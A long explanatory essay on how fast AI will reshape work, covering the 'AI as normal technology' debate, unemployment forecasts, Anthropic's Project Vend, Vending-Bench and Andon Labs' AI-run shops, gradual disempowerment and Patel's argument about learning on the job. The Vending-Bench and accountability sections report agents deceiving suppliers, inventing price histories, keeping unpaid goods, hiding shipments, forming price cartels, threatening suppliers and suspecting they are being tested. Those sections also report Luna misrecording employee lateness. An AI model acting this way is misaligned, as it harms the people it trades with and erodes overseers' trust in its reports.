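Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI could become very powerful and still take decades to change the economy. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant.

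They divide technological change into invention (a new method, such as language models), innovation (products that use it), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion, which may require changes to firms, habits and laws. AI companies have made invention much faster. Each later stage has its own limits, which a better model doesn't necessarily remove.

A hospital tool for detecting sepsis shows what can go wrong in turning an invention into a useful product. Epic, a medical software company, trained it on patient records, and it looked accurate in the company's tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting infections that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor think errors like this explain why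 institutions that make predictions about people, in criminal justice or insurance for example, still mostly rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

Practice in the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because no company could safely put thousands of cars on the road before they drove well. In many firms the necessary knowledge isn't written down, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need separate practice in each industry and sometimes in each company.

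Reorganisation has historically been the slowest part. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found something similar for steam, according to an article from the IMF (2025). Steam's gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small share of the economy. This fits Hulten's theorem, under which even a large saving does little for national productivity if it applies to a small share of national output.

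Instant access to new models doesn't remove these delays. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day.

### Why people might stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of important decisions, through the methods engineers already use for dangerous machinery and computer networks. An AI that pays a company's invoices, for example, could have access to only one account and stop automatically if payments passed a set limit, and auditors could check the records afterwards. In their view, keeping control doesn't require a person to approve everything an AI does, which they think would waste most of the benefit or lead the person to approve things without checking them. They expect more and more human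 work to consist of setting up and monitoring controls and telling AI systems exactly what to do.

They are optimistic mainly because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, which gives firms a commercial reason to control it. In self-driving cars, Waymo had the most cautious safety culture and became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They admit that markets often fail to give firms this incentive when the harm falls on other people, as with fires in garment factories and explosions on steamboats, and they rely on regulation for such cases. The essay does not cover military AI.

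Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will keep control is partly a recommendation. They say their framework is "as much a prescription as a prediction", and that people could choose differently. This makes the prediction hard to test, because if governments handed important decisions to AI, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they had advised against it.

Software engineering is the best place to look for early evidence, because AI is good at it and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a tested product that the team is accountable for. They argue that AI has sped up the building and left the rest largely unchanged. They cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only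 30 per cent more releases.

Those two figures are consistent with their explanation. If more lines of code mean proportionally faster coding, an eightfold speed-up produces 30 per cent more output when coding takes up about 26 per cent of the work. At that share, even instantaneous coding would raise output by only 36 per cent. Studies have estimated that developers spend between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding.

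That ceiling holds only if AI speeds up nothing else. Testing is part of delivery in their scheme, and there is no obvious reason AI can't learn to do most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will also take over more decisions, but say that people will then move on to harder ones, and that the law can keep people accountable whatever machines can do. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who keeps control of the load. But a building site with a crane needs far fewer people to lift things, and accountability likewise guarantees that somebody has a job without determining how many people do.

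The number of jobs depends largely on demand. Farm machinery eliminated most farm jobs because people can eat only so much, whereas cheaper software has so far led people to want far more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI may even increase the number of software engineers. Their argument is plausible for software but less reassuring for work such as bookkeeping, because businesses have little use for more of it.

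### An AI that fits a job made for a person

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, replies that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to people, that it is easy to fit into existing work. The paper compares using AI to a lawyer consulting a paralegal. If this is right, the history of electricity may be a poor guide. Factories had to change because they didn't suit electric motors, but offices already suit people, so an AI that works enough like a person could use the same email, files and instructions. Such a machine is sometimes called a "drop-in remote worker", a term also used in a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The more closely it resembled an employee in how it learned and communicated, the less an employer would have to reorganise to replace one with it.

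Such a machine would also weaken the argument from unwritten knowledge, because new employees start without that knowledge too and pick it up from colleagues over a few months. Teenagers learn to drive in months, some after only ten or twenty hours of driving. The AI Futures Project therefore sees the decades spent on self-driving cars as a sign that machines learn inefficiently, which may change. Whether current AI can learn on the job is disputed, and Dwarkesh Patel thinks slow adoption is a sign that it can't.

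The team also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis detector while its doctors type their questions into ChatGPT. The AI 2027 scenario depends on rapid adoption mainly inside AI companies, governments and the military. The AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models. If the first AI to learn a job like an employee is doing AI research, slow adoption by hospitals would not delay it.

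The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority used AI in some way, including to transcribe dictated notes, but only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The figures evidently depend on who is asked and what counts as use, and neither measures whether any hospital needed fewer doctors.

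*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since if the employee-like machine doesn't exist yet, early adoption would be slow whether or not AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so self-improvement would not remove them, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The limits they describe are real for AI that has to be fitted into each workplace, but if an AI could fit itself in, the remaining delays would come mostly from law, liability and people's preferences.

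### Ten to twenty per cent unemployment, or half a point

In spring 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) forecast a temporary rise in unemployment of half a percentage point. American unemployment was below 5 per cent at the time, so the rise Amodei warned of was at least ten times as large.

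Transformer traces the gap to disagreement about how capable AI will become and how fast it will spread through the economy. Goldman Sachs' figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. In *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market*, the economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace 6–7 per cent of workers over about ten years and to raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points. That means AI displaces about 0.65 per cent of workers each year. If they take eleven months on average to find another job, about 0.6 per cent of workers will be unemployed because of AI at any one time, which matches the forecast. The same calculation gives very different results under other assumptions.

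| Workers displaced | Over | Time to find new work | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 10 years | 11 months | 0.6 points |
| 6.5% | 2 years | 11 months | 3 points |
| 30% | 5 years | 11 months | 5.5 points |
| 30% | 5 years | 2 years | 12 points |

Faster adoption alone raises Goldman's forecast from 0.6 points to 3, and Briggs says the effects would be much larger if the change came early. Amodei's range also requires AI to displace far more people, and its upper part requires them to stay out of work longer. Both depend on how capable AI is. Goldman's economists expect displaced workers to find new jobs because past disruptions have usually faded within about two years. But *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse*, from the American Enterprise Institute, quotes them as doubting that the rise will be permanent "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage" in some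 parts of production.

Amodei's forecast assumes that this advantage is disappearing. The economist Anton Korinek told Transformer that intelligent machines could learn any new jobs more efficiently than people, leaving displaced workers with "nothing to switch to". Goldman's forecast is reasonable if AI stays roughly as capable as it is today, while Amodei's is possible if AI keeps acquiring workers' skills faster than they can retrain. The five years in Amodei's forecast end in spring 2030, so it is too early to call him wrong.

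So far the numbers are closer to Goldman's. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimated in April that AI had reduced American job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, the half-point rise in unemployment would take five years.

### What the employment data can detect

Layoffs are the most visible evidence but probably the least useful. Block announced 4,000 in February 2026 and Snap about 1,000 in April, and both chief executives cited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor found other reasons for the cuts. Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic, and an activist investor was pressing Snap to cut costs. New York State asks companies to tick a box on their mass layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly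 25,000 laid-off workers in the notices.

The tick-box relies on employers to report the cause honestly. More importantly, layoff notices don't count people who were never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI reduces employment through slower hiring, since firms can wait for people to leave. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of American software engineers was still rising, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that would leave roughly 9 per cent fewer jobs than otherwise, without any layoffs. The study excludes self-employed engineers, so it may overstate the loss.

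If employers are hiring less, young people should be affected first. Transformer cites a Stanford study that found a 13 per cent decline in early-career jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This figure is relative, so it would not show a loss that affected both groups equally. The age group is also small enough that such a gap could exist without changing national unemployment much.

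Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which people can do from home. Employers may avoid hiring beginners for remote teams because it is harder to train them at a distance, and this would open a similar gap even without AI. The Stanford team reported in 2025 that occupations suited to remote work didn't account for the whole pattern, but remote work could still account for part of the 19 per cent. A stronger test would compare employers that hire for the same remote jobs but differ in how much they use AI.

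Adoption figures leave out most of what matters for employment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. That looks like the slow spread Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the figure counts a firm that uses AI to write its newsletter the same as one that has given AI agents half its work, so it wouldn't show a few aggressive adopters pulling ahead.

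McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. One would expect this if agents had sped up tasks that weren't holding companies back. The steady share doesn't rule out larger effects at companies already in the 37 per cent, since a company counts once whether its profits rise by 1 per cent or 20. And if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, and employment could fall while profits stayed the same.

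## Project Vend: AI in charge of a small business

In spring 2025 Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of an entire small business in its San Francisco office. The business consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they run things.

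### A month in the office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company nicknamed Claudius and told to make a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, over the office chat system. It could search the web and keep notes, and it paid Andon Labs by the hour to fill the shelves. Its emails reached only Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers without telling it, so it had less power over suppliers than it appeared to have.

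The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for dangerous ones. But it was bad at charging for things. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

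Claudius also let customers talk it into discounts. One employee asked whether a 25 per cent staff discount made sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed that it didn't and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after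 noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described an imaginary meeting in which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. One possibility is that a model trained on human writing, in which shopkeepers have bodies and addresses, will sometimes write as if it has them too during a long conversation about running a shop. Unlike giving too many discounts, which many shopkeepers do, this wasn't a human-like mistake, because people are very rarely wrong about whether they have a body.

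### Better tools and tired customers

Over the following months, newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5) ran the shop with better tools. Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), explains that Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. Weeks when the shop lost money became rare, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London.

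Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures. It had to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite Seymour's management. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. A human manager is useful partly because he is likely to make different mistakes from the person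 he manages, and a company loses that safeguard if it has one copy of a model supervise another.

The improvement came partly from customers growing tired of haggling. Those who tried other tricks still succeeded. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job.

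Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters run their own tests. Their agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). So the shop's profits at Anthropic seem to have depended on customers having mostly stopped trying to exploit it. The sums were also small, with seven machines in company offices making a little over $14,000 in total sales before costs, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

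### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day. The agent emailed wholesalers, whose replies were written by another language model, and told a helper program to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A formula determined how much the machine sold. Each product had a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, a price 10 per cent above the reference would cut sales by about 20 per cent. The formula then adjusted for the weekday, season, weather and variety of goods, and added random noise.

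A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay its fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, meaning its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each step is easy, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can keep taking sensible steps for a long time.

The best early model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. This comparison favors Sonnet because its runs lasted about 120 simulated days on average, while the person got through 67 in five hours. Sonnet still gained more per simulated day, about $14 compared with about $5 for the person. Sonnet's results varied enormously, and in its worst run it sold nothing. Four of the nine models had less money on average at the end than at the start.

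Most failures began with a minor timing mistake. On the morning of the delivery date given in the supplier's email, the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods were due later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon, but the agents treated the error as a crisis. One Sonnet run declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked only once, before the goods arrived, then accused the supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave him one second to pay it back.

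Running out of memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. An agent could see only a window of its most recent 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), plus any notes it looked up. Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after this window filled up, on average, while another model stopped 86 days before it filled up. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a larger window, it did worse.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in September 2026.

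| Model | Average final balance | Share of estimated strong human result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

The last column compares the models' results with $63,000, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. Nobody has earned that amount. At $5 a day, the person in the first Vending-Bench would have made less than $2,000 in a year, though that simulation was easier. Today's models therefore probably do much better than a beginner and much worse than a very good strategist, but neither comparison shows how they would do against an ordinary shopkeeper.

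Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Remote Labor Index in November, came 12th on Vending-Bench, according to 新智元's Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It also suspected that it was in a test, and remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. These suspicions were partly right, so its low rank may understate how well it would run a real machine.

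*AutoVend* (2026), a separate benchmark in which agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit, reports that four of the five agents tested did worse than fixed rules for ordering stock. Fixed rules can't negotiate or find a new supplier, but they reorder reliably.

### The shop on Union Street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna designed the brand, found painters, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired two full-time employees. According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them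 without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain.

By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend shifts. It calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is almost $250 a day. The shop had still not made a profit in August, and the news site SFGATE found no customers there when it visited in September, according to a summary on Slashdot. Plenty of new shops with human managers also lose money, so one unprofitable shop is weak evidence about AI managers.

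Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf for customers.

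In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human being (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). TechFeed, relaying a report by The Decoder, says that Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days meant a formal warning, and further ones meant dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that people at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that "a human boss would probably fire them much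 sooner".

### Making decisions and holding responsibility

Luna gave a sensible answer once somebody asked the right question, and so did Claudius when asked about the staff discount. An AI can make individual decisions well and still be unable to run a business for months, because a manager also has to know when a decision is due. Running a business for longer also raises the risk of failure, since even a small hourly chance of a fatal mistake makes failure over a year almost certain. But Luna's lateness problem came from weeks in which nothing prompted it to act, rather than from one fatal mistake.

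Memory is part of the reason, though more storage would not necessarily help. Luna had written down its attendance policy, and the Sonnet agents in Vending-Bench wrote daily business summaries that they never reread. A human manager who sees an employee arrive late for the fifth time usually senses that something is wrong without checking the handbook. Dwarkesh Patel's argument about learning on the job is about this kind of accumulated knowledge.

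A manager must also resist manipulation without becoming suspicious of everyone. Early versions of Claudius trusted anybody who sent a message. Anthropic blames this largely on training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Fable 5.2 instead suspected that the businesses it traded with were fake, though some suspicion was justified because suppliers in the test really did cheat. A manager has to decide whom to trust on limited evidence, as a good shopkeeper does when using customers' payment history to decide who can buy on credit.

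The Vending-Bench failures show how important it is for an agent to notice its own errors. Trying to stock the machine a few hours too soon did no harm, but the agents lost their businesses through what they did next. Project Vend's checklists helped because they caught errors before they reached a customer. But a checklist only catches errors that someone has foreseen, and nobody at Anthropic had foreseen the proposed onion contract.

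Better models don't solve the problem of accountability. In September's tests all three new models deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier contest, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The score counts only money, so it rewards this behaviour. A human manager who fixed prices could go to prison, which deters many who would otherwise be tempted. An AI has no savings or liberty to lose, so the penalty has to fall on whoever put it in charge.

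Andon Labs accepts that role in its own shops. In Fortune (2026), Petersson says the shops have no human "decision-makers", but the company itself employs the staff and guarantees their pay and legal protection. The company's profile at its investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". The dismissal in August suggests otherwise, because people had to notice the problem, raise it, check the answer and act on it.

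### Gradual disempowerment

Andon Labs runs AI-managed shops but doesn't plan to build a chain of them. Its founders say they are doing it because "this future is coming regardless" and they would rather go first and watch closely. Many firms could reason the same way, each handing over decisions because it expects the others to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that steps like these could permanently deprive humanity of influence over its economy, culture and governments, even if no AI seizes power and nobody intends the outcome.

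The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore hurt institutions that ignore them by striking, shopping elsewhere, voting or refusing orders. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less, and these forms of pressure weaken even if no law changes.

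Competition makes it hard for anyone to avoid replacing people with AI. Suppose a grocer makes a profit of 3 per cent of sales and spends 8 per cent on a human manager. A rival replaces its manager with an AI that costs almost nothing, cuts its prices by 5 per cent, and still makes more profit than before. If the grocer matches those prices and keeps his manager, he loses about 2 per cent on sales. Even if he values his manager and distrusts the AI, he has to switch or close. Kulveit and colleagues think states face similar pressure. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI for administration and defence would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation, as some governments funded by oil revenue already do.

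They expect these changes to reinforce each other. Firms that prosper by using AI gain political influence, which they can use to remove rules that restrict AI. AI-written news and entertainment may make people more comfortable with these changes. In *AI 2027*, officials also come to depend on AI because they fear a rival country, but the worst ending requires an AI with goals of its own. The changes described here could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

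The argument is about what happens once AI managers are better than human ones, so the weaknesses of current ones give people more time but do not refute it. Luna would not put a competent grocer out of business, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point that poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes fully applies to it.

A more serious reply is that people can delegate decisions without losing control. Shareholders leave almost everything to managers and can still replace them. If AI systems do what their owners want, people can also ask them to watch for a loss of human influence and help work out what to do about it. But the grocer's AI could warn him about the trend and still correctly advise him to join it, because he can't stop it alone. He needs a rule that binds his rivals too. Societies have made such rules before, for instance when they banned child labour in factories whose owners could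 not afford to give it up on their own. But workers helped win many of those laws by striking and voting, so rules about AI may be easier to pass while employers still need people.

People might also keep their influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote and own property. This is a good reason to doubt that people who lose their jobs also lose their influence, but it is weaker evidence about a country where almost nobody works, because today's pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour and taxes.

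Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that the pressure is toward people losing influence. Their claim that the loss would be permanent is harder to accept, because people would have to see their influence shrink for years without agreeing on any effective response. Project Vend gives a small reason not to dismiss that claim. After some months, Anthropic noticed that its employees had largely stopped testing the AI shopkeeper, because having one in the office had started to seem normal.

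### Laws that require a human decision

Some governments already require that a person make certain decisions. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2026, California banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI's decision. Supporters of such safeguards could cite the AI agents that went beyond what they were authorised to do that year as a reason for caution.

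The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Employers who use such a system must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. The Act counts systems for recruiting, promoting and dismissing workers as high-risk, but the oversight requirements don't apply to them yet. Once they do, they could affect businesses like the Stockholm café, where the lead agent screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the job offer.

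These rules affect the grocer's problem because if every shop in the state must have a person decide on dismissals, no shop loses business to another in the state by doing so. But the rules don't apply outside the state, and shops in California compete with online sellers elsewhere. Governments that fear falling behind another country also have reasons to relax such rules.

A law that requires a human to make a decision also doesn't guarantee that the person thinks about it. Luna's recommendation would probably have passed California's test, because people at Andon Labs knew the employee and reviewed the case. A manager at a large company who reviewed 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. If she approved nearly all of them, the AI would in practice be making the decisions, and her role would mainly be to take the blame for them.

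Dismissal is also unusually easy to regulate, because it happens on a particular day and someone has to sign for it. Luna exercised most of its power through smaller choices, such as what to order, how many people to schedule on a Saturday, and which late arrivals to record. The employee kept his job for weeks because Luna left 11 of his late arrivals out of its records, and no law required a person to check the records.

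## Dwarkesh Patel's argument that replacing workers requires learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can't replace most workers until it builds up experience on the job, as people do. He made the case in June 2025 in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay on his website, Dwarkesh Podcast, and has since revised parts of it. Luna, Andon Labs' AI shop manager, lost track of its own staff handbook. After a few months, a person in the same job would have known many things about the shop that aren't in any handbook.

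### Workers who improve and models that don't

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks that begin and end with text, so language models ought to be good at them. He rated their work five out of ten, and it bothered him most that the work did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what his audience liked.

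Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by playing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong for the next pupil, who has never played. No beginner could play Charlie Parker just from reading the notes, however good they became. Written instructions are also the main way users can teach a language model anything.

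Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled, because collecting training data on each task was fairly easy. Patel thought that if progress did stall, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. That limit is high for a sceptic, and well above the share of all workers that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace in ten years.

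### The biologist's slides

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay an industry of suppliers to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. One environment might teach the model to use a web browser, and another might teach it to build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since people don't rehearse every program they might use before they start a job. He sees AGI as not close if models won't soon be able to learn this way.

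He illustrates the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that classifying images is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thinks the researcher overlooked what makes the biologist valuable. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so a model trained for it might need training again for the next laboratory. She also makes a hundred other judgements a day, which change from day to day. Building a training programme for each would take more work than it saved, while a new colleague could learn from a few examples and an explanation.

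The example is more persuasive than the argument about spending. A company that expected a human-like learner in three years would still want to teach its current model Excel, because customers will pay for that model in the meantime. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, so that each copy doesn't have to learn them. The spending suggests that companies don't expect a human-like learner within months, but it is poor evidence of what they expect by 2029.

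### What a model can retain

Suppose the biologist spends a morning correcting a model's mistakes about her slides. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, already store what it learned about macrophages in general. The weights don't change while people use the model, so her corrections aren't stored in them.

The model may well improve during the session, because the corrections stay in its context, the material it can take into account at once. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. That improvement was lost when the session ended.

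One solution would be a context long enough to hold months of work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel explains why this would take so much memory. Llama 3 70B, for example, uses 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as it retains in its weights for each token of training data. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour at work takes in about two million words in six months, or three million tokens. Llama would need about a terabyte to hold them, seven times the size of the model. A video record of the same six months, at a million tokens an hour, would need over 300 terabytes.

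Newer model designs store context more compactly, but Patel sees a deeper problem than memory. He argues that learning a job means compressing experience into intuitions, which keeping a complete record doesn't do. Models also tend to get worse as their context fills up.

Notes take much less space to store, but they retain only what somebody thought to write down. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. The biologist could write that cells with a certain outline aren't macrophages, but she may not be able to describe everything she notices.

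Retraining does put new lessons into the weights, but a morning's corrections are usually too few to teach a model much, and the new training may damage old abilities. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* points out that retraining a model from scratch is increasingly expensive, while repeated smaller rounds risk "catastrophic forgetting". Developers can instead leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares adapters to sticky notes in a book. They work for small updates, but turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

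### How much experience a skill takes

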